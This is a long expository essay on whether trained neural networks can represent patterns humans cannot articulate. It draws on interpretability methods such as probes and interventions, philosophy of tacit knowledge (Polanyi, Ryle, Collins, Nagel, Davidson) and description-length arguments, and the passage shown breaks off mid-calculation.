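# Whether machine learning systems can represent structure that humans cannot articulate

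## What the claim says and what would have to be shown

Machine learning programs learn their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some outperform human experts at choosing moves in a game or reading medical images, and neither the experts nor the programs' builders can say how. One possible explanation is that the programs have picked up real patterns that people cannot put into words. That explanation combines several claims, and a program's success supports only some of them.

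### How a network learns

Most of these programs are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit (or "neuron") in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer, perhaps a probability that a mole is malignant.

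At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Engineers then feed in examples whose answers they already know. For each example, a training procedure measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower it, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The procedure repeats this many times over a large collection of examples. Game-playing networks can learn without known answers. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, played against itself, and its training used the results of those games to correct the weights. Nobody writes down which patterns the network should use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what goes on within networks, says that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn".

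After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, so a layer of 1,000 neurons turns each photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers.

Engineers therefore have a complete record of the calculation and can repeat it exactly, but this does not explain it. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by present standards, has over 60 million weights. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* the computer scientist Jason Yosinski says that to understand it "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) compares the problem to one in neuroscience, where researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still lack a meaningful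 understanding of the animal. An explanation has to leave out most of the detail. It should show which aspects of the input mattered, what the output would have been if they had differed, and when the network is likely to fail.

A process is usually called opaque when a person cannot follow or survey its relevant steps. An opaque process may still rely on a pattern that people can articulate. For example, nobody could follow the arithmetic of a network with 60 million weights, but the network might sort leaves by whether they are longer than they are wide, which is a pattern anyone could state.

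### Structure, representation and articulation

Structure means a regularity in a domain that helps someone to predict or act in it, such as the rise and fall of the tide at a harbour. The term excludes random noise and coincidences in a single dataset, such as a run of rainy Tuesdays in one year's weather records.

"Representation" is harder to define, because machine learning researchers often apply the word to any internal state of a network. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts this broad usage with the one in the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation has to help explain what a system does. Harding proposes three criteria: a pattern of activations carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion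 lets representations explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines a network that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the network mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That suggestion makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a noun as a verb.

Information on its own is cheap. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, to take an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), and they do so whether or not anything makes use of them. The standard measure is mutual information:

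I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a lamp lights exactly when the coin lands heads, seeing the lamp removes all the surprise, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp lights at random, the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the coin carries as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this symmetry would be a problem if representation only meant carrying information. He adds conditions about use and illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates by the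 map uses only the information about the streets, and someone who mops up spilled milk with it uses neither kind.

A representation, then, is an internal state of a system that carries information about something and that the system uses in producing its output.

To articulate a pattern is to state it in words or symbols, for example as a rule or formula, so that another person can apply it without the machine. Naming the pattern is not enough, and neither is saying "whatever the program would choose". A student who studies a program's games and comes to play the same way has learned something from them, but if she cannot tell another person what to do, she has not articulated what she learned.

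### Three senses of "cannot"

The statement that people cannot articulate a pattern may mean any of these:

- nobody has stated it yet;
- it has no statement short enough for a person to use;
- no human could grasp it at all.

People can use a pattern without having stated it, as they do when they recognise a face. A woman can pick out her brother in a crowded station at once, but she could not describe him well enough for a stranger to do the same. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully state. Her inability to give such a description does not show that it is impossible, since someone with a ruler and enough photographs might produce one.

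The grammatical gender of German nouns shows how a description can be complete but too long to use. There are partial rules, but the only complete statement is a dictionary that lists the nouns one by one. Each entry is easy to understand, yet nobody could hold a conversation while looking up every noun. Hewitt and colleagues consider a related objection to their view, that existing words can describe whatever a machine has learned if the description is allowed to be long. They concede that such a description may be possible for any concept, and reply that a long and cumbersome one stifles communication. If their concession is right, much of what seems inexpressible in machines can be put into words, though the description would be too long to use.

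By far the strongest of the three claims is that machine learning systems can represent patterns beyond all human grasp. No example can illustrate such a pattern, since a person would have to grasp the example. The nearest comparison is with other animals. A dog can learn a great deal, but no amount of teaching will get it to understand prime numbers. This claim is easy to mistake for the weaker ones, because people who fail to state a pattern cannot tell from their failure whether nobody has stated it yet or nobody ever could. It also matters which people are meant, since a specialist with twenty years of practice may be able to use a statement that is useless to a beginner.

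### The four conditions

The full claim that a system represents structure humans cannot articulate requires four conditions: the system performs well, the pattern is real, the system represents the pattern, and humans cannot articulate it. All four have to involve the same pattern. A network might perform well because of a pattern that every expert already knows, and also represent another that nobody can articulate but that contributes almost nothing to its performance.

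A system can perform well by luck. If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and a researcher who tries many programs on a small test will likewise find one that scores well by chance. A system can also have real ability without having found a pattern unknown to people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. A chess program that relies on computing power may judge positions by rules that people gave it and win because it examines far more continuations than its opponent can. Yetman makes the same point with a driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting place. Her arrival does not show whether she had a map,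 tried every route in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there.

A pattern in the collected data may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a network learns to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and the photographs of the poisonous ones all came from a laboratory that laid its specimens on grey cloth. The network could score perfectly by responding to the cloth. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. The risk of mistaking a shortcut for a discovery is greatest when no human can check the pattern by eye, because either one would appear as unexplained accuracy.

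A network does not represent a property if it contains information about that property but never uses it. Networks compute many quantities on the way to an answer, and Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Finding traces of a subtle property in a network therefore does not show that the property contributes to the network's success.

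The remaining condition, that people cannot state the pattern, often fails because they could state it once they looked. For example, a network trained on ten years of a bakery's receipts may accurately predict when the rye bread will sell out. The pattern may turn out to be that it sells out the day before a public holiday, which the baker had never mentioned because nobody had asked.

### Human and machine concepts

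Researchers often picture the question as two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. H − M is then what only humans represent, and M − H is what only machines represent. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presented this picture in a 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, and both Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues reproduce it. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim's example of something in M − H was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol.

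The items in the circles are concepts. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. Their example is the concept of a beak, which helps in identifying birds. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can recur across different contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural human description. If concepts had to be describable by people, M − H would be empty by definition.

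The diagram illustrates the question but offers no evidence on it. Hewitt and colleagues say they take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise, and Schut and colleagues call the existence of M − H a hypothesis. The boundaries in the diagram are also imprecise. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts which seem to lie in the overlap, such as whether a text is positive or negative in tone, would turn out on inspection to differ between people and machines. Placing a concept in M − H means only that humans do not have it at present, and it may become shared as soon as somebody explains it. An alien concept, one that no effort or explanation could translate into human terms, would have to stay in M − H permanently.

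### Probes and interventions

Researchers find out what information an activation carries by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the activation. Suppose a network receives sentences in English or French, and one of its layers has just three neurons. A French sentence produces the activation (3, −1, 2). The probe has a weight for each number, say (1, −2, 2), and computes the inner product by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results, which gives 3×1 + (−1)×(−2) + 2×2 = 9. An English sentence with the activation (1, 2, −1) gives 1 − 4 − 2 = −5. If the totals are positive for French and negative for English across many sentences not used to train the probe, the layer carries information about the language. Geometrically, the three weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the inner product measures how far an activation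 extends along it, which is why researchers often model a concept as a direction.

A probe with many weights might itself compute the property or memorise the examples. Barez and colleagues describe a check in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that reaches 95% on the real labels has found something in the activations if it reaches only 55% on random ones, but has shown mainly that it can memorise if it reaches 90%. A failed probe proves less, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple model to read. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, so the researcher must already have a name for the property or an instrument that records it. An ordinary probe can therefore find a known property in an unexpected place, but it cannot by itself find a concept that nobody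 has labelled.

Probes show that information is available, and interventions test whether the network uses it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations during the calculation. In the example above, subtracting the probe's weights (1, −2, 2) from the French activation (3, −1, 2) leaves (2, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0, so the probe can no longer identify the language. Subtracting the weights again gives (1, 3, −2) and a total of −9, well on the English side. If the network's task is to continue each sentence in its own language, and it now continues the French sentence in English, the direction influences the output. If nothing changes, the network may never have used the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Yetman compares the second possibility to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where preventing only one would not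 have saved it. An intervention can also alter more than the intended property, because one set of numbers may carry several kinds of information. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings after the change as before.

### Which evidence bears on which condition

Contests with experts and tests on new cases measure performance. To find out whether a pattern is real, researchers test the system on data from other places and periods, or remove the suspected cue and check whether the system is still accurate. For example, a network that responds to grey cloth will fail on mushrooms photographed in a wood. Showing representation requires both probes and interventions because, as Yetman argues, behaviour alone can never establish it.

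Evidence about whether people can articulate what a machine has learned comes from attempts to state, shorten or teach it. One success refutes the claim that people cannot articulate a pattern, but many failures do not prove that claim, because someone may still succeed later. Failed attempts can therefore support the modest claim that nobody has stated the pattern yet. The stronger claims need an argument that every attempt must fail, either because the shortest possible statement is too long or because human understanding is too limited.

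## Philosophical arguments about knowledge that cannot be put into words

Philosophers were looking for arguments that people have knowledge they cannot put into words long before neural networks were of much use. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known account of this tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

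### Polanyi's account

Someone who recognises a friend relies on the shape of the eyes, the set of the mouth and many other details, but her attention is on the face. Polanyi called her awareness of the details subsidiary and her awareness of the face focal. He thought that in all knowing we rely on particulars that we cannot list while attending to a whole that we recognise. If we turn our attention to the particulars, we lose the whole. Thalmann recounts two of Polanyi's illustrations of this in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (2026). A word soon loses its meaning for a person who repeats it while concentrating on its sounds, and a tightrope walker who concentrates on her feet will probably fall.

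Polanyi extended the account to experts. An experienced doctor may sense what is wrong with a patient from posture, voice and complexion, but be able to name those signs only afterwards, if at all.

In his example of the bicycle, Polanyi could state the rule himself. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and riding in a curve pushes her upright again. The curve she needs depends on her speed and on how far she is leaning:

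1/r = g tan θ / v²

Here r is the radius of the curve, g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of lean and v is the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at twice that speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because she could not measure the angle and work out the radius in time.

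A cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, but the regularity she relies on can be written in one line, and a physicist can apply it on paper. Her inability to state the regularity is therefore evidence of a limit on what cyclists can articulate, not evidence that the regularity cannot be put into words.

Polanyi also argued that written rules never replace skill entirely, because a reader has to judge when a rule applies and how to carry it out. Thalmann illustrates this with Fogbank, the codename of a material used in American nuclear warheads. When the responsible agency tried to make it again after about 25 years, it still had documents describing the process but no longer knew how to carry it out, partly because almost all the experienced staff had retired or left.

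Readers of Polanyi disagree about how far his claim goes. On a weak reading, people could in principle state the tacit part of a skill, but doing so would be impractical or would spoil the performance. On a strong reading, no statement could capture it. Thalmann prefers the weak reading and draws on Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), which holds that nobody can reduce such knowledge to instructions that work in any context, but that a skilled person can convey it by demonstrating, correcting and giving examples. Even the strong reading doesn't support the idea that there are patterns no human could grasp, because a person who has tacit knowledge has already grasped it.

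The phrase "Polanyi's paradox" now usually refers to a problem for programmers, who cannot write instructions for a task if nobody can say how to do it. A column in Communications of the ACM uses the paradox to explain why AI gained abilities in almost the reverse order to a baby. Using rules that people supplied, programs played chess and reasoned like specialists long before they could recognise a face. Recognition improved once the internet provided enough labelled pictures for networks to learn from. Training can therefore get a pattern into a machine without anyone having to state it.

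The column also criticizes "Polanyi's revenge", the habit of training networks even on tasks that people can already explain. It cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple, and some companies that turn their written procedures into data so that a network can relearn them. Someone who saw only the trained network might think it held something inexpressible, even though the company had already written the procedure down.

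### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between knowing that something is the case, such as that Sussex is an English county, and knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), a paper about the kind of knowledge that neural networks produce, quotes his example of a witty person who makes good jokes and detects bad ones but cannot give a recipe for either.

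Ryle's main argument was a regress. Suppose people could act intelligently only by first consulting a suitable rule. People can also consult a rule well or badly, since they may pick an irrelevant one. To do it well, they would first have to consult another rule, and before that another, so nobody could ever start. People must therefore be able to do at least some things intelligently without first consulting a rule.

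People may still be able to state the rules. Ryle thought that people generally learn a practice first and extract its principles later, and he mentioned Izaak Walton's book on fishing and Mrs Beeton's on cooking. Such books help novices, but experts rarely think of the rules.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in "Knowing How" (2001), denied that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing a fact. They pointed out that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form as "Hannah knows where to buy a bicycle", which clearly reports that she knows a fact about some shop. On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She has to know this under what they call a practical mode of presentation, which is roughly how a rider knows it, rather than how someone who has only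 read a description does.

Critics have replied that the practical mode of presentation is Ryle's knowing how under another name. Even if skill is knowledge of a fact, the analysis does little to make it easier to express. Hannah may know the fact only as "this is how I do it", said while riding. A listener who cannot watch her learns nothing from that, so she has not articulated her skill.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

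Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, examined why some knowledge stays unstated. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he described knowledge as explicit if people can pass it on through "strings", his term for physical patterns such as marks on paper or bits in a computer's memory. He divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how people happen to deal with one another. A master carpenter may keep a trick secret from her apprentice, or not mention it because she assumes everyone knows it. She may also not realise which of her habits matter. As Thalmann argues, much of the mystery about trained networks could be of this sort. A network might rely on a cue that nobody has noticed, but that specialists would understand at once if somebody pointed it out.

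Somatic tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins returned to Polanyi's cyclist in "Bicycling on the Moon" (2007). In low gravity a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider might have time to apply the formula for balancing. On Earth the only obstacle is that people think too slowly. Networks have no bodies in this sense, but Thalmann finds a parallel in the people who study them. The full record of a network's arithmetic is too large and detailed for them to reason with. Whether a shorter description must exist is a mathematical question.

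Collective tacit knowledge belongs to people as members of a society. It includes knowing when a joke is in poor taste, or how cyclists and drivers give way to each other in a particular city. Such conventions keep changing, and Collins argued that nobody knows how to build a machine that keeps up with them by taking part in the society. If an attendant had to keep updating the machine's rules, all the social understanding would be the attendant's. Engineers can retrain a network on fresh data, but Thalmann objects that people still choose and filter the data, and that a network is not a member of the community that others can blame, trust or exclude.

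Those objections concern the network's social standing. A network could still represent the pattern of what people find rude without being answerable for its own rudeness. In any case, people have collective tacit knowledge and, according to Collins, machines lack it. If he is right, it belongs in the humans-only part of Been Kim's diagram and gives no reason to expect anything in the machines-only part. The other two kinds of tacit knowledge do apply to machines, but they support only the more modest claims that nobody has yet stated what a network relies on, or that no statement of it is short enough to use.

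Collins also thought that a bodily skill becomes explicit when a machine performs it, because engineers can analyse the machine part by part. Lowney (2026) disputes this in *The Rise of the Machine*, a paper for the Polanyi Society, arguing that no description of a machine in terms of physics and chemistry is complete. A full physical account of a steam engine would not show whether the engine was working or broken, because that depends on what engines are for.

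Neither position quite fits trained networks. Collins's inference is plausible for a bicycle-riding robot whose engineers wrote the steering rule, but training can produce a machine that rides without anyone knowing what rule it follows. Lowney's argument applies to every machine, and he accepts that even a sieve is irreducible in his sense. The argument therefore gives no way to distinguish a network that has found an unknown pattern from an engine that its designers fully understand.

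### Whether a trained network has tacit knowledge

The simplest argument that neural networks know how to do things is based on their performance. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* points out that we normally check whether someone knows how to do something by asking her to do it. A girl who converses fluently in Italian knows how to speak it, whether or not she can recite a rule of its grammar. Networks recognise images, transcribe speech and play Go, and people who do these things often have no idea how they manage it. If we say that the people know how, it seems arbitrary to deny that the networks do.

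The paper acknowledges that networks make mistakes that no person would. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too slightly for anyone to see, can lead a network to classify it as a car. Such errors suggest that a network that matches human performance may rely on something humans do not, but they do not show whether this is a real pattern or a shortcut.

Lowney also argues from structure, using the example of a portrait of Ida B. Wells made up of many small photographs. Viewers rely on the photographs to see Wells, but they lose sight of her if they focus on the photographs themselves. Units in a network likewise combine many inputs into a result that none of the inputs contains. Training also resembles practice, since repeated correction strengthens some connections and weakens others until performance improves. Lowney regards the calculations in the middle layers as too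 tangled to unravel, and compares this to Polanyi's claim that we cannot fully specify the clues we rely on.

The comparison is loose. The viewer of the portrait loses sight of Wells when she attends to the parts, but a network's calculation continues unchanged while a researcher inspects its activations, so disruption by inspection does not explain why networks are hard to understand. Researchers can also change those activations and see what happens to the output.

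In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), Stephen Stich offered a way to describe such inner states without calling them knowledge in the full sense. He discussed psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. People cannot normally become aware of these states, and the states do not combine freely with the rest of what a person thinks. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a certain grammatical rule, and she believes that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But the rule only helps her understand sentences, so she does not draw that conclusion.

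The states of a specialised network look similar to Stich's subdoxastic states. A network that classifies skin lesions may contain a state that tracks how ragged a lesion's border is, but be able to use that state only for diagnosis. The parallel is incomplete, because Stich defined subdoxastic states by their contribution to a person's beliefs, and a skin classifier may have no beliefs. Still, his account shows that a state can carry information and guide a performance even if its owner cannot report it, so a representation does not need to be conscious.

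Those who deny that networks have tacit knowledge say that the case for it leaves out the knower. Polanyi used "indwelling" for the way people absorb tools and bodily skills until they attend through them to something else. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the pavement at its tip rather than the handle in his palm. Thalmann argues that nothing like this happens in a network. The label "cat" means something to the people who set the task, but the network means nothing by it. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, largely agrees, although he finds much structural likeness between networks and human tacit knowing. Networks, he writes, imitate the movement from clues to a whole, but no embodied being experiences the whole as meaningful. He allows that a machine made of different materials might one day have such experience.

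Polanyi thought of computers as formal systems that work only with what he called "unformalized supplements" from the person using them. In discussion questions on Lowney's work, the Polanyi Society asks whether this still describes the relation between people and neural networks, and notes that it is unclear whether Polanyi anticipated machines that learn from data. People choose the task and interpret the answer, which gives his view some support, but they do not supply the pattern that connects the task to the answer, at least not knowingly.

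If Thalmann and Lowney are right, it may be wrong to say that a network knows anything. Its state could still track a real pattern that people cannot articulate, just as a barograph traces changes in air pressure without meaning anything by it.

Thalmann's other, more important objection is that a network does not necessarily have tacit knowledge just because nobody can explain how it succeeds. People may fail to explain a process because it is badly documented, very large, or dependent on an accident of the data. A calculation that adds a million random numbers is hard to follow, but it involves no skill for anyone to articulate. Calling an unexplained success "tacit knowledge" gives no evidence about its cause.

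*Deep Learning and Knowledge* takes a middle position. It accepts that networks have knowledge how, but denies that they generally provide what it calls knowledge with a rationale, which people can justify with a wider theory. In an example it borrows from Leibniz, people in the ancient Mediterranean had always seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours, and had no reason to doubt that this happened everywhere. At some times of the year, it does not happen in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception, while more observations from the Mediterranean would only have made people more confident in their mistake.

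The paper argues that people cannot supply an explanation of this kind for a result they find unintelligible. It accepts, however, that research into explaining networks may succeed, and that knowing how engineers chose the training data already gives some support to a network's results. It takes the second point from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose example is Deep Patient, a network that predicted future illnesses from medical records. Deep Patient did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its builders suspected that the cause was routine screening. Doctors tested so many people for diabetes that the number of tests a patient had was not very informative. This knowledge of the data suggested that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions and not only disease, which its weights had not made apparent.

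The denial is about what people can currently do with networks. It leaves open whether the missing rationale is merely unknown, too long to use, or beyond human understanding.

### Ideas beyond human reach

Thomas Nagel defended the idea that reality may have aspects no human could conceive. His argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people are permanently unable to grasp truths that others grasp. Someone whose mind never develops beyond that of a nine-year-old cannot understand general relativity.
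2. There could be a whole species with that limit, and it could exist even if nobody else were around to understand what it missed.
3. We have no good reason to think that we are not in a similar position ourselves.
4. So there may be truths that no human could ever grasp.

Nagel imagined a philosopher among these limited people who suspects that the world contains things his kind cannot conceive of. He would be right, although he could never give an example.

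In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that any mind has a built-in structure that restricts which hypotheses it can form, so there are probably thoughts that humans are not equipped to think. Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. Since human minds also evolved and have their own ways of forming concepts, McGinn saw no reason to expect that we can grasp everything. He thought that we cannot grasp the property that explains how brains produce consciousness.

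One weakness of Nagel's argument is that people, unlike rats and monkeys, can extend their abilities by writing things down, building instruments and inventing notation. Nobody has shown where this process stops. The third premise is also only that we cannot rule something out, so it supports only the conclusion that such truths may exist.

Even if some properties are closed to human understanding, it does not follow that any machine has found one. That conclusion also requires the premise that networks form concepts that capture such a property. The premise is not absurd, since networks and brains differ greatly. But McGinn considered how people might come to grasp the explanation of consciousness, by introspection and by studying the brain, and argued that neither could work. He did not infer closure merely from the fact that nobody had explained consciousness. Someone who claims that a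 network has learned a pattern closed to humans would need a comparable argument about that pattern.

### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of wholly alien concepts in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which someone understands the world, and Davidson took having one to go together with having a language. His argument against total difference can be set out in four steps:

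1. If a creature's concepts were entirely beyond ours, it would have a language that we could not translate at all.
2. We have reason to think that a creature is using a language only if we can interpret a good deal of what it says.
3. So nothing could be evidence that a creature has a language that we cannot translate at all. The evidence that we cannot translate its noises would equally be evidence that they are not speech.
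4. So we can make no clear sense of the idea of concepts entirely beyond ours.

He also considered partial failures of translation. To interpret a stranger, we have to assume that we would consider most of her beliefs true, because otherwise we could not work out what her words mean. We can often describe the remaining differences equally well as differences in concepts or in opinion. If she calls a small boat a "ship", she may use the word more broadly than we do, or she may think the boat is larger than it is.

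Nagel objected that Davidson makes reality depend too much on us. He distinguished the thoughts that are possible from the thoughts we could recognise. In his example, people with limited minds could not recognise general relativity as a theory, but physicists would still understand it.

Machines raise a difficulty that Davidson did not discuss, because people can measure a machine's success without translating anything inside it. Imagine a network that uses recordings of ground vibrations to predict whether a geyser will erupt within the hour. When one of its units is highly active, an eruption follows 90% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise. When researchers artificially raise the unit's activation, the network predicts an eruption. Geologists listen to the recordings that strongly activate the unit but can't hear anything the recordings have in common. The researchers have evidence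 that the unit carries information the network uses, although nobody can say what the unit responds to.

Davidson's second step does not apply to this kind of evidence. He was writing about a creature whose noises might or might not be speech, where interpreting them was the only way to tell. With the geyser, a clock and a camera show that the network has got something right. His argument therefore does not rule out structure that people cannot articulate.

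It still raises a problem for the word "concept". Suppose the unit is highly active but no eruption follows. It may have misfired, or it may have correctly detected some underground condition that leads to an eruption only nine times out of ten. To tell which, the geologists would need some idea of what the unit is supposed to detect. Harding's requirement that a representation can misrepresent runs into the same problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the requirement as a test in which researchers alter the activations and predictably make the network treat an input that lacks some property Z as if it had Z. Researchers who cannot identify Z independently cannot say that the input lacks it. They might find an instrument that tracks Z, but they would then have begun to translate what the unit represents into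 their own terms.

The geyser network is also not a case of total failure of translation, because people made the recordings it takes as input and everyone understands the prediction "eruption within the hour". People share at least that much with any network whose success they can measure. The disagreement is then about the states between input and output. Davidson would say that there may be no fact about whether the network has a different concept or only a different opinion there. Researchers have more evidence than his interpreter did, since they can change those states one at a time. That may narrow the choice without always settling it.

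### Alien concepts and Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's internal calculations produce its outputs. They start with the same two sets as Kim's diagram and define an alien concept as one that the machine uses in its calculations and that is "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. They argue that if a network had many alien concepts and depended heavily on them, trying to understand it might be hopeless.

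Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and give it two forms. In the strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that its implicit knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. In the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour under the same condition. They allow people sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools in both forms. Someone might also have to invent new words for the machine's concepts.

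With these allowances, even the strong principle is compatible with much that people cannot articulate in practice. For example, the complete list of German noun genders would count as understandable. The principle rules out only important concepts that people could never understand, no matter how good the explanation or how long they had to study it.

The idea owes much to the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued by analogy with computing that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being can explain. A pocket calculator can do only a few things, but a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A newer computer may be faster, but it cannot compute anything that an older one could not. If explanation works the same way, humans crossed the threshold to universality long ago, and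 a superior intelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory. This would answer Nagel, because the people in his example would be like the calculator, and there would be no further threshold above us.

The analogy is incomplete. Alan Turing proved that a universal machine is possible by describing one, which he could do because he had an exact definition of a computing machine. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation. Universality in Turing's sense also guarantees only that a person could carry out a network's calculation, while Explanatory Optimism requires that the person could come to understand it. Suppose a clerk worked through AlexNet by hand, multiplying by each of its 60 million weights just once and taking ten seconds each time. She would need 19 years without a break for a single photograph, and longer in practice, because the network uses many of its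 weights repeatedly. At the end she would have the right answer but might have no better idea of why it was right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the class of explanatory complexity to later work. If the class includes only intelligences that humans can understand, the principle is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any actual network. If the class includes every possible intelligence, the principle contradicts Nagel outright and needs a strong argument.

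They call the principle a conjecture, state that they "provide no arguments for the truth" of it, and invite others to prove or refute it. They argue that interpretability research depends on the principle, and that researchers should consider changing direction if even its weak form turned out to be false. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it does not make it more likely to be true.

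## Formal arguments about description length and computation

Mathematicians can measure the length of a description exactly. This lets them prove that most patterns have no short description, though they can almost never prove this for a particular pattern.

### The shortest program

In the 1960s, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others proposed measuring the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

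K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object written as a string of bits, U is a fixed programming language, p is any program in U that prints x and stops, and K is the length of the shortest such program. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. Switching to another language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

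Suppose a function takes 20 yes/no inputs, such as whether a patient has each of 20 symptoms, and gives a yes/no answer. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs, so a complete table of the answers has 1,048,576 bits. There are therefore 2^1,048,576 possible functions of this kind.

A page of 3,000 characters carries about 4,000 bits, because English is so predictable that each character adds only a little over one bit. There are fewer than 2^4,001 descriptions of that length or less. Even if each described a different function, the share of functions that fit on a page would be below

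2^4,001 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,044,575

which is less than one in 10^314,000. A book of 250 pages would not help much, since the share would still be below 2^−48,575. Writing out the whole table takes only about 262 pages.

Inventing new words does not avoid the problem. A new word shortens the descriptions of the functions it suits, but a reader also needs its definition, which adds to the total length.

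The same counting argument also limits machines. AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights take up about 2 billion bits at 32 bits each. The table for a function of 31 yes/no inputs has about 2.15 billion bits, so AlexNet could not represent most such functions however long it trained. Since most patterns are too long for both people and networks to represent, the counting argument is no reason to think that networks hold patterns people miss.

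### Why a learned function cannot be arbitrary

The functions that networks learn are unusual among all possible functions. If someone filled in the table by tossing a coin, 10,000 of its entries would give no information about the others, and any learner would get about half of those wrong. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2017) by training networks on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised every label but did no better than chance on new photographs.

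Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. They give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose positions over any length of time can be calculated from one equation and a starting position. On their account, a network generalises to the extent that it learns such regularities from its training data.

A calculation shows why success on new cases requires a compressible pattern. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 entries of the table and then gives the right answer for 99% of all 1,048,576. Anyone could reconstruct the table from three things:

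- the 10,000 examples, which take 21 bits each (20 for the inputs and one for the answer), or 210,000 bits in all;
- a list of the network's errors, which takes about 85,000 bits if written efficiently;
- the training program, which might be a few pages long.

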